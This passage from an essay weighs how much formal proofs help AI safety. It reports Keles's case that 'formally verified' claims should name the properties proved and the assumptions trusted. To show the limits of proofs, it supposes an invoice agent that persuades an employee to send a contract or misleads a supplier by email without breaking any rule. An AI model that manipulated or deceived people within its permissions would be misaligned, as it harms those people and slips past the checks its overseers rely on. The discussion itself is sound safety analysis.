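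Supporters of proofs also argue that as AI systems get better at finding security holes, they may find every hole in the software around them, so only proved software would withstand their attacks. Opponents answer that an AI system can cause harm without breaking any software. The invoice agent could persuade an employee to send the contract, or mislead a supplier in an email that the policy permits. Both arguments seem right. If so, how much proofs help with AI safety depends on how many of the serious harms require an action that the safety code forbids. The permissions that make an agent useful reduce that number.

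Keles raises a different problem, which affects even the narrow proofs. People used to assume that a "formally verified" system had a meaningful theorem, because proofs took years and researchers staked their reputations on them. Other experts reviewed systems such as CompCert and seL4 and built on them, and these systems still had bugs. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by a thousand, far too much for experts to review as closely. He also finds a bug report more convincing than a proof in one respect, because anyone can reproduce the bug, while one mistake in a definition that few people will read can undermine a theorem about all inputs.

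He expects proofs to work best deep inside a system, for example in a database, where engineers can define correct behaviour exactly. Closer to the user, correctness depends more on taste and circumstances. In a permission service, the engine that evaluates rules is like the database, while the company's idea of an acceptable email is closer to the user.

Keles therefore wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties they have proved, what they trust and what they haven't proved. The invoice company couldn't advertise a verified agent under this rule. It could say it has proved that the permission check allows exactly the emails its written rules permit, as long as the facts about suppliers and files are correct. It would have to add that it has only tested the code that collects those facts and sends the emails, and that it trusts its network settings,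 its key storage and the people who approve requests.
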